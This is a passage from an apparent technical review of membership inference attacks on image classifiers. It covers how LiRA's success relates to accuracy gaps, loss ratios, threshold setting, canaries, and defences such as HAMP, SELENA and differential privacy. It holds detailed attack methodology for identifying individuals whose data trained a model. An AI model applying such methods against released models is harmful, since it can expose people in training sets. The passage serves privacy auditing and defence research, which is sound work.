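They take this as evidence that early stopping protects members by keeping the gap small. Early stopping does reduce leakage here, but it also lowers test accuracy, which was still rising at the last checkpoint. A developer who followed the usual practice of keeping the most accurate version would therefore keep the one that leaked most. Stopping at checkpoint 2 would have nearly eliminated the leakage this attack can detect, but test accuracy would have been 8.5 points lower.

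In the last three rows, leakage also grew while the gap narrowed. Between checkpoints 4 and 6, the TPR more than doubled and the gap fell by one point. Once the model classifies nearly all its training images correctly, further training can still raise its confidence in them, and LiRA can detect that higher confidence.

Xinlei He and colleagues saw the same pattern in a MobileNetV2 trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. After 20 epochs, the gap between training and test accuracy was 20 points and the best-informed attack was 58% accurate. The gap levelled off at about 30 points around epoch 40, but the attack kept improving and reached 78% accuracy by epoch 60.

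They therefore looked for a better predictor than the gap. One candidate was entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its confidence in one class and high when it spreads its confidence across several. They calculated the entropy of the model's output for every member and non-member, then measured how far apart the two distributions were. Across their CIFAR-10 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.991 with the success of an attack that uses only confidences, compared with 0.756 for the gap.

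The relationship was close enough to estimate the attack's accuracy as 0.416 + 0.716 × distance. For one CIFAR-10 network with a distance of 0.492, this gives 76.8%, and the attack's actual accuracy was 76.0%. The close match is less surprising because the attack uses the same confidences that the researchers used to calculate the entropy. The formula estimates average accuracy, so it cannot show how many members an attacker could identify with few false alarms.

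*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that attack accuracy correlated strongly with the gap between training and test accuracy, and that every attack improved steadily as training progressed. Both quantities usually grow during training, so a correlation across checkpoints is weak evidence that the gap causes leakage.

### One network or many

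Rahmani and colleagues attacked more than 1,000 ResNet-18 models, which they trained by different methods but with the same training and test images. Leakage rose clearly with the accuracy gap, but the TPR at 0.1% FPR differed by a factor of up to 10 between models with the same gap, and the more accurate of these models tended to leak more. Among models with the same test accuracy, the TPR differed by a factor of up to 100, and those with larger gaps leaked more. The gap between average test loss and average training loss gave a smoother trend than the accuracy gap, but the TPR still differed by a factor of up to 10 between models with the same loss gap.

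Carlini and colleagues had earlier plotted leakage against the gap for a more varied set of CIFAR-10 models, including plain convolutional networks and Wide ResNets of several sizes, trained with different optimisers (variants of gradient descent) and different augmentation. Models with larger gaps were again easier to attack overall, but leakage differed 100-fold between some models with identical gaps. Guessing achieves a TPR of 0.1%, so in such a pair one model was close to safe against LiRA, while the attack found around 10% or more of the other's members. They also found that more accurate models clearly tended to leak more.

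The results of Rahmani and colleagues are mostly compatible with this work, although they present their conclusion, that the gap predicts leakage better than test accuracy does, as contradicting it. Both sets of results show that leakage rises with the gap, that models with the same gap can differ greatly in leakage, and that more accurate models can be more exposed.

The disagreement about test accuracy probably comes from what each team varied. A larger network can be more accurate and also leak more, so accuracy and leakage will tend to rise together in a collection of networks of many sizes. Rahmani and colleagues never changed the network. They improved accuracy through training methods such as augmentation, which also narrowed the gap and reduced leakage. When Carlini and colleagues kept the network fixed and strengthened the augmentation, their models also became harder to attack.

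Another explanation, from Rahmani and colleagues, is that the earlier models may have trained on different images, some of which were easier to attack. This could matter for small training sets, but it is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference between models trained on large random samples of CIFAR-10, because those samples would contain similar shares of ordinary and unusual images.

Even for a fixed network, the gap is an imprecise guide to leakage. Rahmani and colleagues' tables include two ResNet-18 models with similar gaps but a 29-fold difference in TPR. The cutout-and-mirror model has a gap of 17.5 points and a TPR of 4.61%, while checkpoint 2 has a gap of 17.7 points and a TPR of 0.16%. The first had fitted 98.9% of its training images and the second 86%.

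Comparisons between datasets are even less reliable. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models both had 100% training accuracy, with test accuracies of 90% and 65% respectively. The AUC was higher for ImageNet, as its larger gap would suggest, but the CIFAR-10 models were easier to attack at low false positive rates.

### Wider and deeper networks

Widening a network, by adding filters to each layer, is the best-studied change that can raise both accuracy and leakage. Carlini and colleagues found that larger networks leaked more in both families they tested. *Canary in a Coalmine* (2022) reports that attack success rose reliably as 28-layer Wide ResNets became wider.

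*A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization* (2022) found that wider networks leaked more even when each network was stopped at the epoch with the best validation accuracy, so training for too long probably doesn't explain the difference alone. The wider networks were also more accurate. At every width, more epochs lowered the test error and increased the leakage, much as in Rahmani and colleagues' checkpoints. A developer who tunes width and training time for accuracy alone may therefore increase leakage without noticing. The paper also argues that extra width can be an advantage when the developer regularises the network suitably.

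In *Parameters or Privacy*, Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022) proved a version of the result for a much simpler model, linear regression with more parameters than training examples. They showed that, for normally distributed data, vulnerability to membership inference grows with the number of parameters. They also proved that ridge regularisation, which penalises large parameters, can increase the vulnerability in this setting, so a technique that developers use against overfitting does not automatically protect members.

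Extra width does not help every attack. *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks* (2024) studied two-layer networks whose training pushes many training examples to the same distance (the margin) from the boundary between classes. Its attack looks for examples at the margin. The share of training examples at the margin stayed about the same as the networks became wider, and almost no test examples were at or beyond it. This result concerns one attack on shallow networks, so it does not contradict the findings on Wide ResNets.

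Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos's *SoK* compared ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers, along with other model families. On CIFAR-10, all three ResNets had about 99.6% training accuracy and between 93.0% and 93.6% test accuracy. Attack success stayed close to 50% at every depth. The attacks were much weaker than LiRA, however, so this is limited evidence about how depth affects leakage.

### Small gaps and weak attacks

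Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using seven optimisers and varying the strength of dropout and of two penalties on large parameters. Nearly all these models had small gaps. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent, training accuracy was 94.23% and test accuracy 93.07%. The Adadelta optimiser produced a much less accurate model (75.87% and 74.78%), but its gap was just as small.

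The attack's average success stayed between about 50% and 54.5% in all these tests. Less accurate models with small gaps resisted it as well as more accurate ones did. The two researchers concluded that leakage depends more on the gap than on the model's accuracy or the technique used to train it. They did not test data augmentation.

This supports the link between the gap and average attack success, but it does not rule out serious exposure for some images. The attacker trained a classifier on the target model's confidences for images whose membership was known. It had no shadow models and did not have the images' correct classes, so it could not run even the correctness attack.

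The measure of attack success is also a problem. On Carlini and colleagues' models, LiRA achieves 8.4% TPR at 0.1% FPR, which is a balanced accuracy of only 54.2% at that threshold. Among Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos's results, that figure would look like a failure. They acknowledge that a few vulnerable images probably explain their own small departures from 50%, and leave studying those images to later work.

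### What an auditor can conclude

A large gap between training and test accuracy proves that a model leaks some membership information. *Quantifying Membership Inference Vulnerability via Generalization Gap and Other Model Metrics* (2020) proves that the gap guarantees a minimum attack accuracy, and that no attack can guarantee more if the attacker knows only the gap and the proportion of members. With equal numbers of members and non-members, that minimum is the accuracy of the correctness attack. Hiding or blurring the model's confidence scores does not lower it, because the attack needs only the predicted class.

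Even when the gap is large, an attacker may be unable to identify any member with confidence. Checkpoint 2 had a gap of 17.7 points, which gives the correctness attack a balanced accuracy of 58.9%, but at a 0.1% false positive rate LiRA found hardly more members than guessing would.

A small gap rules out a highly successful correctness attack, but it does not limit what an attacker with more information can learn. Because the gap is an average, it can also hide exposed training points. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) shows this variation between points exactly for linear regression. For each training point, it calculates how much higher the model's expected loss would be if the point had been left out. The difference is largest for points with unusual inputs and labels far from what the underlying pattern would predict. It shrinks for every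 point as the dataset grows, but a few such points can remain much more exposed than average.

The gap is most useful for comparing versions of the same network trained on the same data, where a narrower gap usually means less leakage. Even then, an auditor cannot approve a model on its gap alone, given the tenfold differences among Rahmani and colleagues' models. The auditor also needs to run a strong attack and count how many members it finds at a low false positive rate.

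## Retesting the attack on better-regularised ResNet-18 models

Jebreel and Sánchez tested how well LiRA works when a developer trains ResNet-18 in ways that limit its overconfidence on training images. The accuracy gap hardly reflects this overconfidence.

Jebreel and Sánchez also scored the attack differently, arguing that earlier tests of LiRA made it look more dangerous than it would be in practice. In those tests, researchers usually set the attacker's threshold using the target's true membership labels and assumed that half the tested images were members. They rarely checked whether a second run would flag the same images.

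### Three ways of training the classifier

For each way of training, Jebreel and Sánchez trained 256 models on random halves of the data, so that every image was in the training sets of exactly 128 models. Each model took one turn as the target while the other 255 served as shadow models. The main comparison has three versions:

- The baseline follows Carlini and colleagues. It uses cropping, mirroring, cutout and mild weight decay, with no dropout.
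- The regularised version replaces cutout with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area. It also rotates and recolours images, adds 10% dropout and doubles the weight decay.
- The fine-tuned version starts from a network that has already trained on ImageNet and trains it for five more epochs on CIFAR-10, with stronger dropout and weight decay. This network is an EfficientNet-V2, a newer convolutional design, so the architecture changes too.

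| | Baseline | Regularised | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 99.94% | 98.78% | 98.70% |
| Test accuracy | 93.63% | 94.09% | 97.00% |
| Average training loss | 0.0032 | 0.1351 | 0.1210 |
| Average test loss | 0.2272 | 0.2535 | 0.1647 |
| Loss ratio | 71 | 1.88 | 1.36 |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 10.27% | 2.72% | 0.52% |
| TPR at 0.001% FPR | 3.96% | 0.25% | 0.07% |

Regularisation removed almost three-quarters of the leakage at 0.1% FPR and slightly improved test accuracy. In Rahmani and colleagues' augmentation experiments, some of the models that leaked least had probably not finished fitting their training images. Incomplete fitting is unlikely to explain the lower leakage here, because the regularised model classified nearly 99% of its training images correctly.

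When Jebreel and Sánchez fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 instead, the attack's TPR at 0.1% FPR fell further, to 0.78%, and test accuracy was 95.1%. Pretraining seems to account for most of that drop.

The table somewhat overstates the benefit of regularisation because it uses the version of LiRA that estimates a separate spread for every image. The version with shared spreads worked better against the regularised models, with a TPR of 3.48% at 0.1% FPR and 0.69% at 0.001% FPR. If an attacker picked the better version for each model, regularisation would reduce the TPR at 0.001% FPR about sixfold, compared with sixteenfold in the table.

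The attack also tested only shifted and mirrored copies of each image, although the regularised models had trained on rotated and recoloured copies too. An attacker who tested all four kinds might find more members.

### What the loss ratio measures

The loss ratio compares the average test and training losses, and it is easier to interpret if these are converted back into typical confidences (strictly, geometric means). The baseline's typical confidence is 99.7% on training images and 80% on test images, compared with 87% and 78% for the regularised version.

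The ratio fell because the regularised model was less confident on its training images. Its training loss was 42 times the baseline's, and its test loss was slightly higher. The accuracy gap changed much less, from 6.3 points to 4.7.

Across 41 configurations, covering several datasets and networks, models with higher loss ratios generally leaked more. The rank correlation between the ratio and LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR was 0.78. Some of the configurations come from a separate set of tests on a WRN-28-2 trained on CIFAR-10, attacked with the shared-spread version of LiRA:

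| Training method | Loss ratio | Test accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop and mirror | 714 | 93.0% | 8.5% |
| Crop, mirror, rotation | 239 | 93.4% | 8.0% |
| Crop, mirror, cutout | 26 | 93.8% | 5.9% |
| Crop, mirror, cutout, 25% dropout | 3.1 | 92.2% | 2.2% |
| Crop, mirror, cutout, 50% dropout | 1.75 | 90.0% | 1.0% |
| Crop, mirror, rotation, recolouring, CutMix | 1.59 | 93.7% | 1.9% |
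| Crop, mirror, cutout, very strong weight decay | 1.00 | 18.9% | 0.1% |

Dropout reduced leakage but clearly lowered accuracy, while the combination with CutMix reduced leakage with almost no loss of accuracy. The model in the last row had no detectable leakage because it had learned very little, so the ratio needs to be read alongside accuracy.

The ratio is less useful for comparing different networks or datasets. Under the same version of the attack, the baseline ResNet-18, with a ratio of 71, had a TPR of 9.1%, slightly higher than that of the WRN-28-2, which had a ratio of 714. A CIFAR-100 network with a ratio of only 10 leaked more than either. A developer can calculate the ratio without running an attack, so it is an easy warning sign to check when comparing versions of one model, but it cannot replace the attack.

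### Setting the threshold without the answers

In most LiRA experiments, the researchers set the threshold so that exactly 0.1% of the target's scores on known non-members exceed it. A real attacker cannot do this because they don't know which examples are non-members.

Jebreel and Sánchez therefore set the threshold using shadow models, whose training data the attacker knows. For each of the 255 shadow models, they found the threshold that would give the intended FPR, then applied the median of these thresholds to the target.

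This hardly mattered against the baseline, where the attack had an average FPR of 0.101%, close to the intended 0.1%, and a TPR of 10.2%. The average FPR rose to 0.189% against the regularised version, with a standard deviation of 0.871 percentage points across targets. Such a large spread relative to the average suggests that the threshold worked for most targets but produced far too many false positives for a few.

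The shared-spread version largely avoided the problem, with an average FPR of 0.103% on the regularised models (standard deviation 0.032 percentage points). The failures therefore seem to come mainly from estimating a separate spread for each image, which Jebreel and Sánchez suggest becomes unreliable when models generalise well.

### Precision when members are rare

An attack's precision depends on the membership prior π, which is the share of members among all the images the attacker might test:

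precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

Suppose an attacker tests 100,000 images against the baseline, of which 1,000 are members, so the prior is 1%. With a TPR of 10.27%, the attack flags about 103 members. With an FPR of 0.098%, it also flags about 97 of the 99,000 non-members. The precision is 103/200, or about 51%. If half the images were members, the same attack's precision would be 99%.

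The next table gives the average precision with shadow-set thresholds and an intended FPR of 0.1%.

| Version | 50% prior | 10% prior | 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 99.0% | 91.9% | 51.2% |
| Regularised | 95.4% | 72.8% | 21.6% |
| Fine-tuned | 83.8% | 37.3% | 5.2% |

The prior affects how much an attacker should believe a positive result, but not how much the model leaks. The right value depends on who the attacker is testing. If a model was trained on 1,000 of a hospital's 100,000 former patients, the prior is 1% for an attacker who tests the full patient list, and much higher for one who already has a short list of likely participants.

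Low precision gives a flagged person some deniability, but the attack can still be useful. Against the regularised version, a positive result raises the probability of membership from 1% to about 22%. That would be poor evidence in court, but it could help an investigator decide whom to look into first. Jebreel and Sánchez acknowledge that moderate precision "may still provide targets for further investigation."

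### The strictest threshold

An attacker who wants fewer mistakes can aim for an FPR of 0.001%. Each target has only about 25,000 non-members, so this allows a quarter of one false alarm. When the researchers set the threshold on the target itself, they therefore got no false alarms and a precision of exactly 100%, whatever the prior. Thresholds from the shadow models give a more realistic picture:

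| Version | LiRA's spreads | TPR | FPR | Precision, 10% prior | Precision, 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Separate | 3.99% | 0.002% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Regularised | Separate | 0.22% | 0.033% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| Regularised | Shared | 0.64% | 0.002% | 96.7% | 80.1% |
| Fine-tuned | Separate | 0.08% | 0.017% | 70.8% | 49.1% |
| Fine-tuned | Shared | 0.08% | 0.002% | 83.5% | 59.3% |

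The 66.5% precision for the regularised version has a standard deviation of 34.9 points because a single false alarm changes the result so much. At a TPR of 0.22%, the attack flags about 56 members of one target's training set. Its precision at a 1% prior is 100% with no false alarms and about 36% with one.

The average FPR of 0.033% is also misleading. Its standard deviation was 0.466 points, which is possible only if at least one of the 256 targets had an FPR above 6%, or more than 1,500 false alarms. An attacker would notice that something was wrong after testing thousands of images on that model, but not after testing a single person's record.

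With shared spreads, the attack could still identify about 160 of the 25,000 members of a regularised model's training set, with few mistakes at a 10% prior. It could identify about 1,000 for the baseline. Regularisation therefore protected most of the members an attacker could otherwise have identified.

### Do repeated runs flag the same images?

Jebreel and Sánchez used the regularised ResNet-18 for their 12 runs with different random seeds. They counted an image as flagged in a run if the attack, at 0.001% FPR, identified it as a training image for at least one of the 128 models trained on it. They measured the overlap between runs by dividing the number of images flagged in every run by the number flagged in at least one run.

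Pairs of runs overlapped by about 50% on average. Only 367 of 4,833 images appeared in all 12 runs, an overlap of 7.6%. At a 0.1% false positive rate, this overlap was 15.2%.

The 7.6% overstates the disagreement between runs, because each extra run can only reduce the number of images flagged by every run and increase the number flagged by at least one. A typical run flagged about 1,550 images, so the 367 flagged by every run make up nearly a quarter of its list.

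More than half of the 4,833 images were also marginal cases, which the attack caught in at most one of the 128 models in any run. Counting only images caught in at least two models cuts the total to 2,260, of which 321 are common to every run, and raises the overlap to 14%.

Rankings were steadier. For each image, Jebreel and Sánchez took the logarithm of LiRA's likelihood ratio in every model, and subtracted the median for models trained without the image from the median for models trained with it. The average correlation between two runs' rankings of all 50,000 images was 83.5%. Agreement was weaker at the very top:

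| Images in the top list | Shared by two runs, on average | Shared by all 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26 | 6 |
| 500 | 330 | 134 |
| 5,000 | 4,157 | 2,633 |

Images that dropped out of a list usually still ranked close to it. Of those that reached the top 1% in one run but missed it in another, about 70% were still in the top 3%, and 90% in the top 6%.

From these results, Jebreel and Sánchez conclude that LiRA is better for ranking images by risk than for picking out a small set of vulnerable ones. They also argue that vulnerability depends on chance events in training as well as on the image itself, which is true of any single model.

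However, the two sets of 100,000 models in the privacy onion experiments produced near-identical rankings, which suggests that an image's average vulnerability is very stable when measured with enough models. Much of the disagreement between rankings based on 256 models is therefore probably measurement noise, although the comparison is loose because the privacy onion models were trained differently.

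### Disagreement between attacks

Jebreel and Sánchez retrained both the target and shadow models. In *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the target fixed and repeated only the attack. Their main target was a ResNet-56, a deep but thin network, trained on 15,000 CIFAR-10 images to an average of 89.3% training accuracy and 80.9% test accuracy. They built each of seven attacks six times with different random seeds, using the same 30,000 other images.

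Two builds of the same randomised attack found sets of members that overlapped by less than 40% on average. Most of the variation came from how the attacker divided and shuffled the data for the shadow models. This result was measured at an FPR of 10%, although Jebreel and Sánchez cite it as applying at 0.1%. At 0.1%, the agreement was weaker, and most attacks consistently found fewer than ten of the 15,000 members.

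Different attacks also tended to find different members. Wang and colleagues conclude that a privacy test based on one run of one attack can understate the risk, because it may miss members that another run or attack would find. This is nearly the opposite of what Jebreel and Sánchez conclude.

To show this, they combined four attacks, including LiRA, and flagged an image as a member if all six builds of any one attack agreed that it was. At 0.1% FPR, the combination found 5.0% of members, compared with 0.5% for a single LiRA run and 1.0% for the best single attack.

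This is good evidence that the attacks pick up different information, but it does not show that an outsider could achieve 5%, because Wang and colleagues set the thresholds using the true membership labels, a practice that Jebreel and Sánchez criticise. Wang and colleagues also ran LiRA with only 20 shadow models, so the combination was compared with a weakened version of that attack.

Some attacks were more consistent on very unusual images. When the researchers added 300 deliberately mislabelled images to the training data, one attack flagged almost the same ones every time, with an overlap of more than 90%.

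### Risk in one released model

Instability across retraining does not protect the people whose data trained a released model. Suppose a hospital publishes one model, and an attack correctly identifies 160 of its patients. Retraining might have exposed a partly different 160, but that does not help the patients already identified. If the hospital publishes a newly trained model every month, instability could increase the total number of people exposed. Jebreel and Sánchez acknowledge that their results do not imply that a fixed model is free of risk.

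Averaging over many training sets can also hide risk in the one a developer used. *Lost in the Averages* (Guépin, Krco and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of measuring an image's exposure. The usual way is to train models on many random datasets, half of which include the image. The paper's alternative is to keep the rest of the training set fixed, train half the models with the image and half with a substitute, and otherwise vary only the random starting parameters. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) had already defined a similar test, in which the image and the dataset stay the same across trials.

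Guépin and colleagues ran LiRA on residual networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They called an image high-risk if the attack on it had an AUC above 80%. The usual method missed 40% of the images that were high-risk in the particular training set. When they defined high risk as a TPR above 60% at a 10% FPR, the usual method missed 67%.

Some of these images were probably close to the cut-off, because the two sets of AUCs had a correlation of 0.88. Still, the result fits the onion effect, in which an image's exposure depends on what else is in the training set. A developer who wants to know the risk of releasing a particular model should therefore test with its training set fixed, and not rely only on averages over random subsets.

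### When the attack is a real threat

In their *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, Jebreel and colleagues, three of the four researchers behind the retest, set out five conditions for membership inference to be a real threat:

- Learning about membership could reveal something sensitive and new about a person.
- The target's training accuracy is at most 10 points above its test accuracy.
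- Its test accuracy is within 5% of the best result on the dataset.
- The attack finds some members at an FPR near zero, with a precision of at least 95% at a 10% prior.
- The attack is affordable.

They reviewed 13 attacks on a range of datasets, which gave 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Only 16 met the precision condition, and none met all of the last four conditions. They conclude that strong defences may reduce accuracy for little benefit.

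Their survey is a fair criticism of how researchers have chosen their targets. Of the 37 combinations with enough information to calculate the accuracy gap, 27 had a gap of more than 10 points. But failing one of the conditions does not show that a published attack would fail on a better target, since the attack may never have been tested on one.

The conditions are also questionable, because the retest showed that the accuracy gap is a poor test of overfitting. The baseline ResNet-18 passes with a gap of 6.3 points, despite a loss ratio of 71.

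The condition on compute is also strict. The review classes any attack that needs two or more extra models as computationally expensive, and treats an attack as disproportionate if it takes as much compute as training the target. Jebreel and Sánchez trained their 256 ResNet-18 models in about 29 hours on one consumer graphics card. That is 256 times the compute needed to train the target, but well within the means of an individual.

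The other numerical conditions can be applied to the three CIFAR-10 versions in the retest. The best accuracy listed in the review is 99.5%, so a competitive model must reach at least 94.5%. The precision column uses shadow-set thresholds, a target false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.001% and whichever version of LiRA did better.

| Version | Accuracy gap (limit 10 points) | Test accuracy (minimum 94.5%) | Precision at 10% prior (minimum 95%) |
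|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.3 | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| Regularised | 4.7 | 94.1% | 96.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 1.7 | 97.0% | 83.5% |

None of the three models meets every condition, which supports the review's conclusion. But the regularised ResNet-18 misses only the test accuracy condition, by 0.4 points, and a developer without a suitable pretrained network might well release a model like it. The case that LiRA poses little danger is much stronger for the fine-tuned network, where LiRA found fewer than one member in 1,000 at the strictest threshold and its identifications were less reliable.

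## Testing defences and data deletion on the most exposed images

If LiRA finds 3% of a model's members, a person whose photograph was in the training set still doesn't know whether it was one of those found. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, argue that researchers should judge a defence by how well it protects the most exposed image. In their view, tests on whole datasets have made several defences look much safer than they are.

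### A "defence" that exposes one person

Their first argument uses a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame", which produces no classifier. It outputs 1 if one particular image is in the training set and 0 if it isn't, so it completely exposes that image and reveals nothing about any other.

Suppose an attacker tests every image in a dataset D against this output. For all images but one, the output has no connection with membership, so the attacker can only guess, and guessing finds members and flags non-members at the same rate. Recognising the one exposed image adds very little:

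TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|D|,

where |D| is the number of images tested. With 50,000 images and an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR is at most 0.102%. By that measure the defence is almost perfect, and testing it on a larger dataset would make it look better still. TPR at a low FPR counts confident identifications across the whole dataset, so it misses this one.

### The most exposed image in CIFAR-10

To measure how uneven the risk is in practice, Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images. They took 64 as shadow models for LiRA, attacked the other 19,936, and scored the results in two ways.

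The usual way to score the attack is to take one model at a time and set the threshold so that the attack wrongly flags 0.1% of that model's non-members. This gave an average true-positive rate (TPR) of about 4%. The attack can also be scored on one image at a time, across the models. For each image, roughly 10,000 models had not trained on it, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows about ten false alarms. Scored this way, the attack had a TPR of 99.9% on the most exposed image.

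The top-ranked images are mislabelled, ambiguous or atypical. They include people labelled "truck", a bird on a car, a boat on land and an airplane without wings. Images like these also get high memorisation scores.

Exposure drops quickly below the top-ranked images. When the researchers pooled the 500 most exposed images (1% of the training set), the TPR at 0.1% FPR was 63%.

### Stable risks and changing lists

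A few images may be almost always exposed, while many more are exposed occasionally. That would explain how the TPR on one image can be 99.9% when Jebreel and Sánchez found that only 7.6% of the images LiRA flagged were flagged in all 12 of their runs.

In a hypothetical case, an attack flags each of 100 very exposed images with 99% probability per run, and each of 2,000 moderately exposed images with 5% probability. A typical run flags about 199 images. Over 12 runs, about 1,019 images are flagged at least once and about 89 are flagged every time. The overlap is therefore under 9%, even though each of the 100 most exposed images is flagged in nearly every run.

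The two experiments also differed in ways that would make Jebreel and Sánchez's lists less stable. They attacked a regularised ResNet-18 with one threshold for all images, at an FPR of 0.001%, which is a hundredth of the rate in Aerni and colleagues' experiment. Aerni and colleagues set a separate threshold for each image using its results in thousands of models, which is more precise than a real attacker could manage.

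So retraining does little to protect the person in the mislabelled photograph. For someone whose picture is only moderately unusual, the risk depends much more on chance in the training run that produced the released model.

### Planting canaries

Training 20,000 models for each new defence is impractical. Measuring an FPR of 0.1% on a single image requires well over 1,000 models, because a smaller number would produce too few false alarms to count. Spreading the test over several images that are all about as exposed as the worst one requires fewer models. Researchers call such images canaries, meaning examples deliberately placed in the training data to measure leakage.

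Aerni and colleagues use 500 canaries and 64 models. Each canary is in the training sets of 32 randomly chosen models, and the other 49,500 CIFAR-10 images are in all 64 training sets. Each model is the target once, with the other 63 as shadow models. This gives 32,000 guesses, half of them about non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to 16 false positives.

The result depends heavily on the choice of canaries. With 500 random CIFAR-10 images, it would be close to the dataset-wide 4%. The 500 most exposed images give 63%, still far below the figure for the single most exposed image. But 500 images with random wrong labels gave a TPR-FPR curve very close to that image's.

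Mislabelled images make good canaries partly because learning one doesn't help the network classify the others. The network cannot learn a rule that predicts random labels, so it has to memorise each image. If the canaries were instead 500 pictures of boats on land, the network would learn that boats can be on land and would no longer need to memorise each picture.

The objection that researchers create the risk themselves by adding canaries is weak for CIFAR-10, because the most exposed natural images include labelling errors and LiRA detects the worst of them almost every time. It would be stronger for a dataset whose labels several experts had checked, which might contain no image as exposed as a frog labelled "truck". For such a dataset, a developer might choose correctly labelled but unusual examples as canaries.

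### Five defences and their weak points

Aerni and colleagues tested five defences on CIFAR-10. Four used a WRN-16-4, a Wide ResNet with about a quarter of ResNet-18's parameters. The fifth, a self-supervised defence, used ResNet-18 because the smaller network was not accurate enough with that method. For defences with adjustable privacy settings, the researchers chose the most private settings that kept test accuracy at 88% or more.

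HAMP trains the network to be less confident, then replaces its confidences with random numbers at each query. It keeps the classes in their original order, so the prediction doesn't change. LiRA relies on confidences, so it does badly against HAMP. The adapted attack instead queries 18 shifted and mirrored copies of the image, records only whether the model classifies each one correctly, and uses the shadow models to learn which patterns of right and wrong answers indicate membership.

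RelaxLoss stops the training loss from falling too far. If the average loss on a batch is below a target level, the next step pushes it back up. Otherwise, training proceeds as usual. Because training is ordinary in most other respects, the researchers used standard LiRA with mislabelled canaries.

SELENA trains 25 teacher networks on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a student network to copy them. For each training image, the student copies only teachers that did not train on that image. SELENA's designers proved that this first stage reveals nothing about an image to someone who queries only that image, but the proof does not cover similar images. Suppose the training set contains a bird labelled "airplane" and a near-identical bird labelled correctly. When the student learns about the second bird, some of the teachers it copies will have trained on the first and may pass on the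 wrong label. The researchers therefore tested SELENA on mislabelled images with a near-copy in the data.

In data-free distillation, a teacher model trains on the private images, a second network generates artificial images, and a student model learns only from the teacher's outputs on the artificial ones. Some earlier papers argued that this protects privacy because the artificial images don't look like the real ones. The researchers failed to build a special attack, but the standard LiRA attack worked.

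The self-supervised defence first trains a network, without labels, to give similar internal outputs for differently altered copies of the same picture, then adds a simple classifier on top. The researchers tested two versions, SimCLR and MoCo. Wrong labels barely affect this kind of training, and the final models gave the mislabelled canaries their assigned labels only 1.3% of the time. The canaries here were ImageNet photographs, each from a different class, and the attack measured how similar the network's internal outputs were for two altered copies of a picture.

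The table gives the TPR at 0.1% FPR for each defence, first for standard LiRA on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and then for the adapted test on canaries. Test accuracies are for the models trained with canaries.

| Method | Network | Test accuracy | Ordinary images | Canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | WRN-16-4 | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| HAMP | WRN-16-4 | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | WRN-16-4 | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
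| SELENA | WRN-16-4 | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Data-free distillation | WRN-16-4 | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| Self-supervised, SimCLR | ResNet-18 | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised, MoCo | ResNet-18 | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |

Only RelaxLoss does worse on canaries than data-free distillation, which looks like the safest defence on ordinary images. Aerni and colleagues do not explain how the canaries' wrong labels reach a student that never trains on the real images. The teacher has memorised those labels, so its outputs on artificial images must somehow carry traces of them.

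The last two columns differ in both the attack and the images. For MoCo, changing the attack alone raised the TPR from 2.0% to 23.6%, and changing the images then raised it to 65.0%. The new attack had access to the network's internal outputs, which standard LiRA did not. An attacker who saw only the final classifier's outputs reached 3.6% on ordinary images. The self-supervised figures therefore apply when a developer releases the whole network, and the risk would be lower for a model available only through a query service.

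SELENA's figure may understate the risk to the most exposed images. The attack's TPR was 13.8% on mislabelled images without a near-copy and 52.7% on those with one. The near-copy was in only half of the training sets, which limited the attack to around 50%. When every training set contained a copy with the same wrong label, the TPR was 99.7%. That case is artificial, because the researchers found no near-duplicates in CIFAR-10 that shared a wrong label, though they found some in which only one image was mislabelled.

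All five defences reduced leakage, and HAMP reduced it by more than two-thirds. But an image is not well protected if an attacker can identify it in 28.5% of trained models with one false alarm per 1,000. HAMP's figure is also probably too low, because LiRA found more than twice as many canaries when the researchers switched off the random confidences. A better attack might find some of those extra canaries even with the random confidences on.

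### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can change what a training procedure outputs. A procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ by one example, and any set S of possible models,

P(model from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(model from D′ is in S) + δ.

With ε = 0 and δ = 0, the example has no effect on the probabilities. A larger ε allows a larger effect, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit set by ε fails.

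If S is the set of models that lead an attacker to answer "member", the definition becomes a limit on the attack: TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ. Both rates are taken over repeated training runs for one image, so the limit protects every image separately, including the most exposed, and name and shame would not meet it.

The limit can be very loose. In 2022, a contestant in Microsoft's MICO competition, kaiyao (2022), in *For CIFAR-10, can we expect the attack accuracy higher than 60%?*, reported that no attack got past 60% on its CIFAR-10 models, even those trained without differential privacy. The organisers replied with the general limit on balanced accuracy,

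(e^ε + δ) / (e^ε + 1),

and pointed out that ε = 4 still permits about 98%. The following table applies both limits, with δ small enough to ignore.

| ε | Highest possible balanced accuracy | Highest possible TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
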